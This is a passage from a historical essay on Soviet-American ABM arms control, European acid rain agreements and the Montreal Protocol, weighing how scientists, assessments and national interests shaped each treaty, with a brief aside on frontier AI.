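Four months before Glassboro, Kosygin already understood the argument about the arms race, though the notes do not show whether he had considered the argument about first strikes. Explaining the arms-race argument to him again was unlikely to help, because he accepted much of the American account of cause and effect but disagreed about which weapons were the danger, and so about what to limit.

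### Pugwash and the ABM Treaty

Soviet and American scientists had been arguing about ABMs for several years by then, mostly in private. Many had met through the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957 with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. Two years earlier, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists had published a manifesto against nuclear war. Before the conferences began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no chance to discuss security policy with each other.

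The main conferences may have mattered less than the smaller meetings that grew out of them. Rani examined the case of the scientist who headed the Soviet delegation, who in January 1964 was deeply sceptical of the American case against ABMs. Later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who had met him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind. The sources differ on his exact views, but this is the clearest evidence that the meetings persuaded anyone important.

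Soviet scientists could read American journals, but the articles mostly discussed American interests. In face-to-face meetings, the Americans could explain why ABMs were bad for the Soviet Union, answer objections and come back the next year to try again. The Soviet participants also came to trust that the Americans were sincere.

The scientists did not speak for their government, but some had personal or institutional ties to the political leadership and to the commission that handled arms control. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs while a Soviet military official argued against it, and the political leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

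Official talks took longer to begin. The two governments were about to announce them in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and negotiations did not start until November 1969. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers. The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a missile base, and ruled out a defence of its whole territory. In 1974 the two countries cut this to one site each.

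### Who changed Moscow's mind?

The best-known account of how the two governments came to cooperate is *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), by the political scientist Emanuel Adler. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories about how one might start. In Adler's account, an epistemic community of American scientists and strategists developed a theory of arms control in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The American government adopted it, the ideas then spread to Moscow, and the ABM Treaty put them into practice.

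Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* focused more on the people who carried ideas across the border and on what happened on the Soviet side. Drawing on Russian archives and interviews, Evangelista concluded that transnational networks "at times" played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since the ideas were American and may have reached the Soviet leadership through the meetings.

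According to the rival account, which does not rely on persuasion, Soviet leaders feared that the Americans would build a better defence than theirs and wanted to save the money that competing would cost. In August 1969 the US Senate let a new American system, Safeguard, go ahead by a single vote. Soviet ABM projects were in trouble. If Soviet leaders no longer believed that an effective defence was possible, they would lose almost nothing by giving up ABMs, and could slow an American programme and gain the arms agreement that Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted.

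The archives support each account in part. The evidence for persuasion is that Soviet officials began to give strategic stability as a reason for limiting ABMs, in private talks with the Americans as well as in public. But Rani points out that they might have borrowed the language to make negotiation easier. There is very little direct evidence that scientists raised ABMs with Soviet leaders. Evangelista told an interviewer that there was less in the Soviet archives than one might hope (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy). However, in a review forum from ISSF, which publishes discussions on international security, he wrote that newer research gives a much richer account of the Soviet side than his own book could.

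The record of the London conversation is the best document for the rival account, because it shows that Kosygin was worried about the cost of ABMs. But he already thought they were very costly in February 1967 and still refused to limit them on their own, so cost alone cannot explain why Moscow agreed in 1972. Something else had to change, whether the American programme, Soviet confidence in the technology or the leaders' view of the danger.

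The terms of the deal had also changed. Kosygin's main demand at Glassboro was that any agreement also cover offensive weapons, and the 1972 treaty came with a freeze on offensive launchers. He may have changed his mind about ABMs less than Adler's account implies.

Rani thought it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had already given up on the technology, which would make the scientists' arguments unnecessary, and that they were still hopeful, which would make the arguments crucial. That seems a fair reading of such a patchy record. A commenter who studies arms control also warned that we can learn little about unofficial talks in general from a case chosen because it is a famous success. The scientists probably helped by giving Soviet leaders a respectable reason for something they were already inclined to do.

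The two governments may never have fully shared a view of the danger. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded without a consensus on its purpose, because its supporters could use it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. Some recent historians also argue that many American nuclear planners never accepted mutual vulnerability and kept seeking an advantage.

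Even an outward agreement was useful, because each government had now formally told the other that missile defences could be destabilising, and each could plan with a little less fear of the other's intentions. Rani thinks this made later talks easier even if some of the agreement was feigned. It probably had little direct effect on the arms race, since neither country had been about to build a nationwide defence and the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972.

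### The American withdrawal in 2002

Support in Washington for the shared view of missile defence began to weaken within about a decade. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Two years later Thomas Schelling, one of the theorists behind the original argument, complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s, as the historian James Cameron recounts.

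A committee of Soviet scientists advised their government not to copy Reagan's programme. They recommended much cheaper countermeasures, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. Their reasoning was close to McNamara's argument to Kosygin in 1967 that offence is the cheaper way to answer a defence.

The treaty outlasted Reagan's presidency and the Soviet Union. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left in June 2002. Bush argued that the treaty belonged to a hostile relationship that no longer existed, and that the country now had to defend itself against a few missiles from smaller states or terrorists. He could reach this conclusion without refuting the old argument about first strikes, as long as he believed that it no longer concerned the main danger.

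The understanding of 1972 thus formally lasted thirty years, but both leaderships readily professed the view behind it for perhaps eleven. The officials who had negotiated it retired, and their successors had different enemies and new technology to consider. Russian leaders, who still had a large American arsenal to worry about, had less reason to change their view. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences, and blamed them on the American withdrawal from the treaty.

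## Acid rain in Europe, 1968–1994

Unlike a nuclear war, which would have ruined both superpowers, acid rain affected European countries unequally because the prevailing winds carried pollution from some of them towards others.

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which turns into sulphur dioxide when they burn. In the air much of the gas becomes sulphuric acid, which falls in rain and snow or settles directly on leaves and soil. Ground rich in lime neutralises the acid. Much of southern Norway and Sweden has thin soil over granite, which neutralises very little, so the acid reaches the lakes. On its way it washes aluminium out of the soil, and dissolved aluminium kills trout and salmon. Power companies built taller chimneys, which cleaned the air in nearby towns but made the problem worse for distant countries because the wind carried the smoke further.

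### Odén's claim and the exporters' doubts

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén described acid rain in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* as chemical warfare among the nations of Europe. He published a full technical report in 1968. An English chemist had coined the term "acid rain" in the nineteenth century, and researchers in England and Canada had worked out much of the chemistry in the 1950s, but hardly anyone took notice, according to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019). Odén had better data than these earlier researchers. Swedish scientists had been collecting rain since 1947 to find out how much it fertilised crops, and their network had since spread across Europe. Odén had added a network for lakes and rivers in 1961. Together the records showed rain and surface water becoming more acidic as Europe's emissions rose.

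Sweden took the matter to the OECD within weeks. Most members of its air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem and that tall chimneys solved it. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, believed he was about to lose the argument when he mentioned that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents. The committee then agreed that acid rain might be worth investigating.

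The exporting countries had a reason to doubt the claim, since they would pay for cleaner chimneys and other countries would get most of the benefit. *Acid Lessons?* (Wettestad, 1996) noted that only about a tenth of the acidity in British rain came from abroad, so Britain had little to gain from its neighbours' cuts. Norway had much more to gain. *Ten billion dying trees*, a 1982 newspaper article by Jackman, put the sulphur falling on Norway at about 250,000 tons a year, 60,000 of them from Britain.

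Some of the doubt was reasonable at first, because nobody in 1967 had measured how much sulphur crossed any particular border, but it became harder to defend. Sprinz and Wahl report in *Reversing Course*, a study of German policy, that by the late 1970s experts in West German ministries knew that tall chimneys spread pollution over long distances and that soils were turning acid. The government still called for more research. Growth had slowed after the oil crisis, and the trade unions had agreed at a 1975 meeting with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt to put the economy ahead of the environment.

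### Measuring who polluted whom

For the UN environment conference in Stockholm in 1972, Sweden prepared a case study of its sulphur problem. Swedish scientists estimated how much of the sulphur came from abroad, the cost of the damage and the cost of preventing it. They calculated that half of Sweden's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within fifty years if emissions kept growing. The conference cited the study in its final report, but it was still one country's complaint against its neighbours.

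The OECD then ran a measuring programme with eleven countries. Researchers listed each country's emissions, measured sulphur in air and rain, and used a model to calculate where the wind carried it. They produced a table of how much sulphur each country sent to every other, which people in the field called a "blame matrix". In 1977 the OECD concluded that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country. Some governments continued to question the amounts, but few still denied that sulphur crossed borders.

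The European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP), which began the same year, extended this work to the communist countries. Governments ran their own stations using common methods, and modelling centres in Norway and Moscow calculated the flows of pollution between countries. The seismologists of 1958 had quarrelled over data that only the Americans had collected. EMEP made such quarrels less likely because each bloc supplied measurements and had a centre that could check the other's results.

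### The convention of 1979

Détente gave the two blocs a reason to sign an agreement, and the environment was one of the easier subjects. They negotiated through the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which both belonged to. In November 1979, 32 countries and the European Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva.

Britain and West Germany had resisted specific cuts, so the signatories promised only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it "as far as possible", using the best technology that was economically feasible. The text gave no figures or deadlines. Governments did commit to exchanging information, monitoring pollution and meeting regularly. They had agreed on part of the science, but not on how much the damage mattered or how soon they had to stop it. Some had probably signed mainly for the sake of East-West relations.

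### West Germany changes sides

West Germany reversed its position within three years, and the lakes of Scandinavia had very little to do with it.

Foresters in Bavaria reported dying pines in 1976. In 1979 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich and colleagues published results from long-term experiments in the Solling hills suggesting that sulphur was acidifying the soil and releasing aluminium. Foresters knew that smoke damaged trees near smelters, but now they were seeing yellow needles and thin crowns where the air was supposedly clean. In November 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* began a three-part series, available in English as *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981), in which experts warned that "a time bomb is ticking" in the forests. Some scientists expected the spruce and fir of the Black Forest to die within ten years. By the summer of 1982, poll respondents ranked *Waldsterben*,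 or forest death, as the country's most serious environmental problem.

In June 1982 Sweden held another conference in Stockholm, on acidification, where West Germany announced its support for cutting emissions. Hinrichsen's *New acid rain data disclosed at Stockholm conference* reported that the experts there generally agreed that acid rain killed fish but were still debating its effects on forests. The West German government had not been moved by the harm to fish for a decade, but the less certain harm to forests changed its position within months, presumably because the trees were German.

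The new policy survived a change of government that October. The incoming interior minister, Friedrich Zimmermann, came from Bavaria, where the damage was severe, and he pushed hard for tighter controls. The Green Party won its first seats in the federal parliament in early 1983, which frightened the older parties. Later that year the government issued an ordinance requiring large power stations, including existing ones, to cut sulphur emissions sharply. By 1986 West German emissions had fallen by more than 30% from their 1980 level.

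The forests were one reason among several. Von Detten, Metzger and Brüggemeier point out in *Der Wald stirbt?!* that environmental officials had prepared many of the measures years earlier but lost to industrial lobbies. The alarm gave them a second chance. The remedy was also affordable. Sprinz and Wahl cite an estimate that a 30% cut in sulphur would cost about 0.05% of national income a year. German firms made equipment for cleaning exhaust gases and could hope to sell it abroad. The government also pressed for similar rules across the European Community so that foreign competitors would face the same costs.

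### The forests that did not die

From 1984, West German inspectors surveyed the forests every year on a regular grid, estimating how much foliage each tree had lost. A tree missing more than a tenth of its leaves or needles counted as slightly damaged, and one missing more than a quarter as moderately damaged. In 1985, *Half of German Forests Damaged by Pollution* in the Los Angeles Times reported a government study's finding that half the forest was affected. That total presumably included the slightly damaged trees, since only 17% of the forest had been moderately damaged or worse in 1984. No earlier survey existed to show how many trees normally had thin crowns.

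The forecasts were wrong. Kandler, in *The air pollution/forest decline connection*, compared them with the surveys up to 1992 and found neither the predicted surge in damage nor any rise in tree deaths. Forest owners had expected to fell an extra 10 million cubic metres of dying timber in 1984 but did not need to. Forests in southern Germany were growing faster than before. Kandler also cited a study of 7,016 survey sites that found damage was linked to tree age and soil type but not to local air pollution.

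Kandler, a botanist, openly opposed the theory and went further than many other researchers. He accepted that sulphur dioxide had killed trees in the mountains between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where power stations burned large amounts of brown coal, but thought pollution an unlikely cause of the new damage in the west. In 1997 the German government also called the early forecasts false, but still blamed pollutants for much of the damage, according to *German forests return to health* (Karacs, 1997). The government had an interest in blaming pollutants, because it could then credit its own laws with the recovery. Von Detten and colleagues report that forest scientists still disagree about whether the clean-air measures saved the forests or the forests were never in mortal danger.

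The timing is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. Some scientists had expected that spruces and pines with symptoms would have to be felled within three years, but existing power stations had until 1988 to meet the new limits. If those forecasts had been right, the damage should have risen sharply in the mid-1980s, before much of the equipment needed to meet the limits was working. Slower harm to the soil is harder to rule out.

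The exaggerated urgency did little damage to the policy. By the time the doubts spread, power companies had installed the equipment and the law required them to use it. Sulphur was also still killing fish in Scandinavia and corroding West German buildings, and some scientists who gave up the forest theory went on defending clean air as a precaution. West Germany had probably acted sooner than its forests required, at a modest cost. Parliament might well have abandoned an expensive remedy, or one it had to renew every year, when the forecast failed.

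The alarm was also less convincing abroad. In 1987 Britain's Forestry Commission said it saw no sign of the type of damage found in West Germany. A British minister who had been told to act because the forests were dying could look at British trees and decide there was no hurry. In Germany the fear persisted after the evidence had stopped supporting it, and in 1988 almost a quarter of people surveyed thought the forest was beyond saving.

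### Did public reporting change governments' minds?

The convention came into force in March 1983, and its members first met that June. The Nordic countries, now with West German support, proposed that all members cut sulphur emissions by 30%. In March 1984 ten countries signed a declaration in Ottawa that they would do so. This "30% club" hoped to pressure other countries, as Time reported in *A treaty to curb acid rain*. In Helsinki in July 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol that made the cut binding. They had until 1993 to reduce either their emissions or the amount crossing their borders by 30% from 1980 levels.

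Levy (1993), in *European acid rain*, called this method "tote-board diplomacy", after the board that displays running totals at a racecourse. The agreements carried no penalties for missing a target, but governments regularly had to report their emissions and plans, so anyone could see which of them were cutting emissions. Levy argued that this public comparison embarrassed the laggards, gave campaigners and sympathetic officials evidence to use in domestic debates, and kept governments discussing the science until more of them accepted it.

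Britain is the best test, because it refused to join the 30% club. In 1984 its environment department argued for joining at a meeting of ministers and advisers, but lost to the state electricity company, which stressed the scientific uncertainty. The company said a 30% cut would cost £2 billion and raise electricity prices by 10%. Friends of the Earth thought a 60% cut in the company's emissions would raise prices by only 4%. The government was also planning to privatise industries and reduce regulation, and the British public was much less worried than the German public.

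In 1986 the electricity company announced that it would fit sulphur-cleaning equipment to three power stations. Its chairman had recently visited Scandinavia, and the first results were arriving from research it had funded on acidified lakes. In 1988 Britain accepted a European Community law requiring a 60% cut in sulphur emissions from existing large plants by 2003.

Levy thought it highly unlikely that Britain would have adopted its sulphur measures without the protocol, because the protocol had become a landmark in the domestic debate. Other researchers whom Wettestad cites give more credit to West German pressure within the Community. The timing doesn't show which mattered more, because the Community had been negotiating its law since 1984 and Britain was under both kinds of pressure before the company changed course. The Community's law also bound Britain, while the 1985 protocol never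 did.

Poland also stayed out of the protocol. It burned mostly its own coal and had little foreign currency to buy Western equipment, so embarrassment alone was unlikely to change its policy. Several other communist governments signed but did very little. East Germany's emissions were higher in 1989 than in 1980. Public reporting presumably works less well on governments that control the press. Most of the large cuts in the East came after 1989, when the communist governments fell and much of their heavy industry closed.

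The more basic objection to Levy's argument is that governments agreed only to cuts they already meant to make. West Germany, for example, had decided on its own cuts before it signed the protocol, and Sprinz and Wahl found the same pattern in its later air pollution agreements. The overall figures are ambiguous. The 21 signatories cut emissions by about 48% by 1993, but Britain cut its by 37% without signing, helped by a switch to gas and the decline of heavy industry. Signatories did better on average, but that would also be true if the countries most willing to cut were the ones that signed.

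The objection is stronger against the 1985 protocol than against the convention. West Germany signed the convention in 1979 with no plan to cut sulphur. By the time it changed its position, the regular meetings and common measurements were in place, and it could raise its new concern with governments that already accepted that sulphur crossed borders. The convention did not cause the German reversal, but it probably made responding easier for other countries.

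### Critical loads and the protocol of 1994

A uniform cut of 30% was simple but arbitrary, because it ignored where the sulphur fell and how much it cost to remove. Industry and negotiators wanted a sounder basis, and from 1982 Nordic workshops developed the idea of a critical load. This is the most pollution that can fall on an ecosystem each year without making long-term harm likely, as AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* explains. In 1988 the members of the convention agreed to base their next negotiations on critical loads and asked each country to map its own.

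For acid, the calculation resembles a household budget. Leaving out nitrogen, a simplified version is:

critical load = W + D − U − R

W is the amount of acid that minerals in the soil can neutralise each year as they weather, and D is the further amount that dust from the air can neutralise. U is the amount subtracted because trees take up some of the neutralising minerals. R is the reserve of these minerals that must reach the lake to keep its water fit for fish. Chemists measure these in equivalents, and 16 grams of sulphur make one equivalent of acid.

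Suppose, with invented numbers, that for one hectare around a Norwegian lake W is 350, D is 50, U is 100 and R is 50. The critical load is 250 equivalents, or 4 kilograms of sulphur a year. If 10 kilograms fall, the excess is 6, and halving it means cutting the total to 7 kilograms.

The next step is to find the cheapest way to do this. Suppose the blame matrix shows that 5 of the 10 kilograms come from country A, 3 from country B and 2 from Norway itself. Preventing one kilogram from reaching this hectare costs 10 million a year in A, 30 million in B and 20 million in Norway. If all three cut their emissions by 30%, the total falls to 7 kilograms at a cost of 54 million. If A alone cuts by 60%, the total falls by the same amount for only 30 million. But A then pays 30 million instead of 15 million, largely to protect fish in Norway.

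RAINS, a computer model, did this for the whole of Europe. Researchers built it at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an East-West research centre near Vienna. The model combined forecasts of energy use, the costs of cleaning equipment, the flows of sulphur between countries and the critical-load maps. Negotiators could choose how much of the excess they wanted to remove, and RAINS found the cheapest set of national cuts that would achieve this. IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* describes this approach as the guiding rationale of the 1994 talks.

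Grennfelt and colleagues think governments trusted the model because they could check its input data. Several of these researchers had worked on the programme and may judge it generously, but their explanation is plausible. A government that had drawn its own map would find it awkward to dismiss it as foreign propaganda. The forest maps were less secure than the lake maps because they assumed that aluminium in acid soil poisons tree roots, which Kandler disputed.

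In Oslo in June 1994, 26 parties signed a second sulphur protocol with a different target for each country. Germany accepted a cut of 83% by 2000 and Britain one of 80% by 2010, both from 1980 levels. Negotiators had used the RAINS model to see where a cut would do the most good for the money, but they could not use it to decide how much Britain should spend to protect fish in Norway. The protocol aimed to remove at least half of the sulphur deposited in excess of critical loads, the amounts nature could tolerate. In 1995 deposition still exceeded those loads on over 110,000 square kilometres of Norway.

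## The ozone layer, 1974–1990

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in September 1987, nobody had shown that ozone was thinning over the places where most people live, and scientists still disagreed about what was destroying it over Antarctica. By contrast, fish were already dying in Norwegian lakes when European governments promised to cut sulphur. The order of events matters in the ozone case because it is easy to credit the treaty to discoveries that came after it.

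### How chlorine destroys ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are artificial compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers began using them in refrigerators in the 1930s because the older cooling gases were poisonous or flammable. They later used them in spray cans, air conditioners and plastic foam, and to clean circuit boards. CFCs react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, which makes them safe in a kitchen but also lets them survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where most of the world's ozone is.

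There, strong ultraviolet light splits the CFC molecule and frees a chlorine atom. The atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The new molecule then meets a single oxygen atom and loses its own oxygen to it:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again and can react with another ozone molecule. It may destroy many thousands before some other reaction takes it out of the cycle. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that damages DNA, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts.

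In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but they knew of very little chlorine in the stratosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a source in June 1974. Because some CFCs last for more than a century, the chlorine would remain for decades even if all CFC production stopped, so governments that waited for visible damage would act too late to prevent further harm.

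### Spray cans and stalemate, 1974–1985

In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory speculative, but the press covered it heavily and Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger health. The agency banned most CFC sprays the next year. Canada, Sweden and Norway brought in similar bans. The legal scholar Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that giving up spray cans cost consumers very little.

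The European Community did much less. Its public was fairly indifferent, CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign currency, and the British government listened closely to the producer Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that company executives often sat on official delegations, and that his team once came across a Community instruction on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

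The American government also lost interest for a while. Computer models of the stratosphere gave a different forecast each time scientists refined them, and officials were reluctant to make new rules after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. In 1982 American delegates said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

In 1983 the United States changed course again and, with Canada and the Nordic countries, pressed for an international ban on CFC sprays. These countries, known as the Toronto Group, had already banned the sprays at home, so their plan would have cost them almost nothing. The Community preferred a limit on production capacity, which would also have cost it almost nothing because its companies were not close to reaching the limit.

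Governments could not agree on controls, so the Vienna Convention they signed on 22 March 1985 contained none. Like the acid rain convention of 1979, it committed them to cooperate on research and future measures. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) says that the Toronto Group also proposed a resolution to negotiate a protocol afterwards. Governments had therefore begun working towards controls before they heard of an ozone hole.

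### The ozone hole and the assessment of 1986

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower each September and October than it had been in the 1960s. It recovered later in the spring, but the yearly loss had been growing faster since about 1979. The scientists had hesitated to publish such a strange result. American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the loss because, according to Benedick, their computers rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. But according to the National Academies' *The Faces of Global Environmental Change*, a NASA satellite had recorded the drop and nobody had yet analysed the data. When researchers did analyse them, they confirmed the ozone hole.

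No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, and scientists could not yet explain it. Most treated it as an anomaly that might have a natural cause. Elsewhere, thirty years of measurements showed no clear loss of ozone. At existing emission levels, the models predicted no worldwide loss for at least twenty years.

In 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP and partners including the European Commission and the West German research ministry published a three-volume assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. About 150 scientists of various nationalities had worked on it for more than a year. They concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. European officials could still argue about the remedy, but they could no longer easily dismiss the forecast as American scaremongering. That September an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used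 CFCs accepted the idea of international controls.

### Bargaining over the cut

Formal talks opened in December 1986. Delegates generally agreed that they needed international measures, according to the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987), but they disagreed about which chemicals to limit, how far and how soon. The Americans wanted to phase CFCs down, eventually by 95%, while the European Community wanted only a freeze. By the end of April 1987, the draft contained a freeze in 1990 and a 20% cut by 1992 (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1987).

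The American position then came under attack at home. Some of Reagan's officials thought a freeze was enough, and opponents of controls suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. In a White House memorandum of 12 May, *Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations*, Bledsoe (1987) was still asking what the American position should be.

Reagan decided in favour of strong controls. His Council of Economic Advisers had calculated that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, and the National Security Archive (2024) credits this study with helping to tip the debate. In June the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for an automatic cut of at least half. A pending lawsuit could also have forced the EPA to regulate American companies alone if the talks produced a weak treaty, according to an internal memorandum published by the National Security Archive. A treaty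 that also bound their competitors would be better for those companies.

More than sixty countries met in Montreal on 8 September, and about two dozen signed the protocol on the 16th. The protocol froze CFCs and then halved them by 1998. It also froze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

Within the Community, West Germany was working towards eliminating CFCs, while Britain, France and Italy urged caution. A committee of the previous, current and next holders of the Community's presidency drafted its positions. Britain's turn on the committee ended in the summer of 1987, although it could still block a decision. The protocol allowed the Community's members to meet their limit on consumption jointly.

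Benedick lists Japan and the Soviet Union among the firm opponents of controls. Japan's electronics industry depended on one CFC as a solvent. The protocol limited the combined total of the chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, so Japan could keep more of the solvent by giving up more of the others. Japan was also following the American position, and in June it and West Germany had asked whether the United States was weakening that position. The Soviet government gained a clause allowing it to count factories already under construction in its five-year plan. These concessions made the protocol easy to sign, so the signatures are poor evidence that either government had become worried about the ozone layer.

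### What scientists learned after the signing

During the last days of bargaining, scientists were flying a converted spy plane over Antarctica. About two weeks after the signing, they announced high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss of ozone so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group set up by NASA, blamed CFCs and halons for the hole. It also found small but significant losses between 1969 and 1986 over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Sunstein lists the panel among the findings that led to the Montreal Protocol, but it reported six months after the signing. Parson (2003), in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, also dates the first resolution of the question to the year after the protocol.

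The models had left out reactions on ice clouds. In the polar winter, reactions on the surface of ice crystals release chlorine from the compounds that normally hold it, and the chlorine rapidly destroys ozone once sunlight returns in spring. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect before the ozone collapsed.

By 1988 the level was about 3 parts per billion and rising. Halving emissions would only slow the rise, so within months the treaty looked too weak. These models had underestimated the danger to the ozone layer, whereas the scientists who predicted the death of West German forests had overestimated the threat to them. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and a year later the European Community's twelve members agreed to eliminate them.

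### Four accounts of Montreal

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) credits an epistemic community, the kind of expert network Haas had found around the Mediterranean. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers and helped them write policy. Haas thought their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation other governments and companies faced.

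This fits the early American laws, which followed the 1974 hypothesis within four years. But many of the same scientists were active in 1982, when American delegates regretted the spray-can ban. Britain also resisted controls, even though British scientists had found the ozone hole. The definition of the community is another problem. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of Haas's group, lists Benedick and his superior at the State Department alongside Rowland and Molina. If the community includes the chief American negotiator, the community is almost bound to have influenced the negotiations.

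Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* gives more weight to the joint assessment of 1986, and argues that scientists matter most when they produce a single authoritative statement that ends the dispute over facts. Before 1986, each government could quote whichever study suited it. The dates support Parson well, because the talks were deadlocked through 1984, European leaders were still rejecting controls in 1985, and by December 1986 almost everyone accepted the need for some. However, American industry may have had its own reasons for changing its position in the same months. A timeline from the American agency NOAA also lists an international assessment in 1981, which had no comparable effect, so an assessment alone was probably not enough. The 1986 assessment also didn't settle how large the cut should be, and American and European officials drew very different conclusions from the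 same three volumes.

Karen Litfin tried to explain that difference in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). According to a review by Parson (1997) in *International Environmental Negotiations*, she set out to apply Haas's theory but found that her evidence did not support it. She argued that science alone could not determine policy, because negotiators also had to assume how fast CFC use would grow. In 1986 the debate began to focus on the effects of long-term growth. Technically trained officials, whom she called knowledge brokers, interpreted the science for their governments and could choose which assumptions to stress.

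Those assumptions greatly affected the projected harm. Haas cites projections in which emissions growth of 2.5% a year did 90% more harm to public health than growth of 1.2%. Over the hundred years the models covered, annual emissions would grow to about 3.3 times their starting level at the lower rate (1.012¹⁰⁰) and about 11.8 times at the higher one (1.025¹⁰⁰). An official could therefore present a much larger danger by assuming faster growth, without disputing any of the chemistry.

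Litfin thought that the hole made the more alarming interpretation easier to accept, even though negotiators claimed to be leaving it out of their calculations. Satellite images of the hole appeared in Senate hearings and in presentations to diplomats. Litfin's claim is hard to test because the people involved denied the influence. The dates are consistent with it, since the hole had been public for more than two years before the signing. But the Community was still proposing only a freeze for much of that time, and American officials had wanted some international controls since 1983. The hole probably made strong controls easier to defend in Washington, but it did not quickly persuade the British or French governments.

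Scott Barrett and Sunstein offered the simpler explanation that the leading state had far more to gain than to lose. Sunstein reproduces these EPA estimates from Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft*. Monetary figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
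| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did the same, so it did not need to know what other governments thought before acting. It would have needed to know if cuts had been worthwhile only when others made them too. But acting alone would have made almost no difference to the ozone layer by 2100, so the United States still had a strong reason to want a treaty.

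The EPA and the Council of Economic Advisers both projected more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls. Much of the benefit of controls lay in the distant future, so its estimated value depended on the discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down later gains. A benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at 2% a year but less than $1 at 5%. The American economists chose a fairly low rate, which raised the estimated benefits, but the benefits could have been fifty times smaller and still exceeded the cost. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as a guide to such problems, but the exact figures hardly matter when the gap is this wide.

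The dates fit this account less well. The EPA's estimates cover the terms of the finished protocol, so they presumably came too late to persuade anyone in the spring of 1987. The Council's study did arrive in time, but the Americans had been asking for a phase-down since December, so the study helped sustain their position more than it created it. The health benefits it estimated also depended on forecasts of ozone loss, which the economists could not have calculated without the scientists.

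Europe is a harder case. Its governments presumably also stood to gain from preventing skin cancer, yet the European Community resisted controls for years. Sunstein allows that it may have misjudged its costs and benefits. If so, governments act on what they believe their interests are, and Haas and Parson were trying to explain those beliefs.

Companies may also deserve more credit than any of the four accounts gives them. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argued that industry had a central role because ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution. American producers had begun looking for substitutes after the spray-can ban and could expect to sell them widely under a global limit. European officials suspected them of secretly having developed some already. The timing fits, since American industry accepted controls a year before Montreal. But many substitutes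 were not ready in 1987, and Benedick thought the treaty itself made research into them profitable. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute of this kind.

### India, China and the Multilateral Fund

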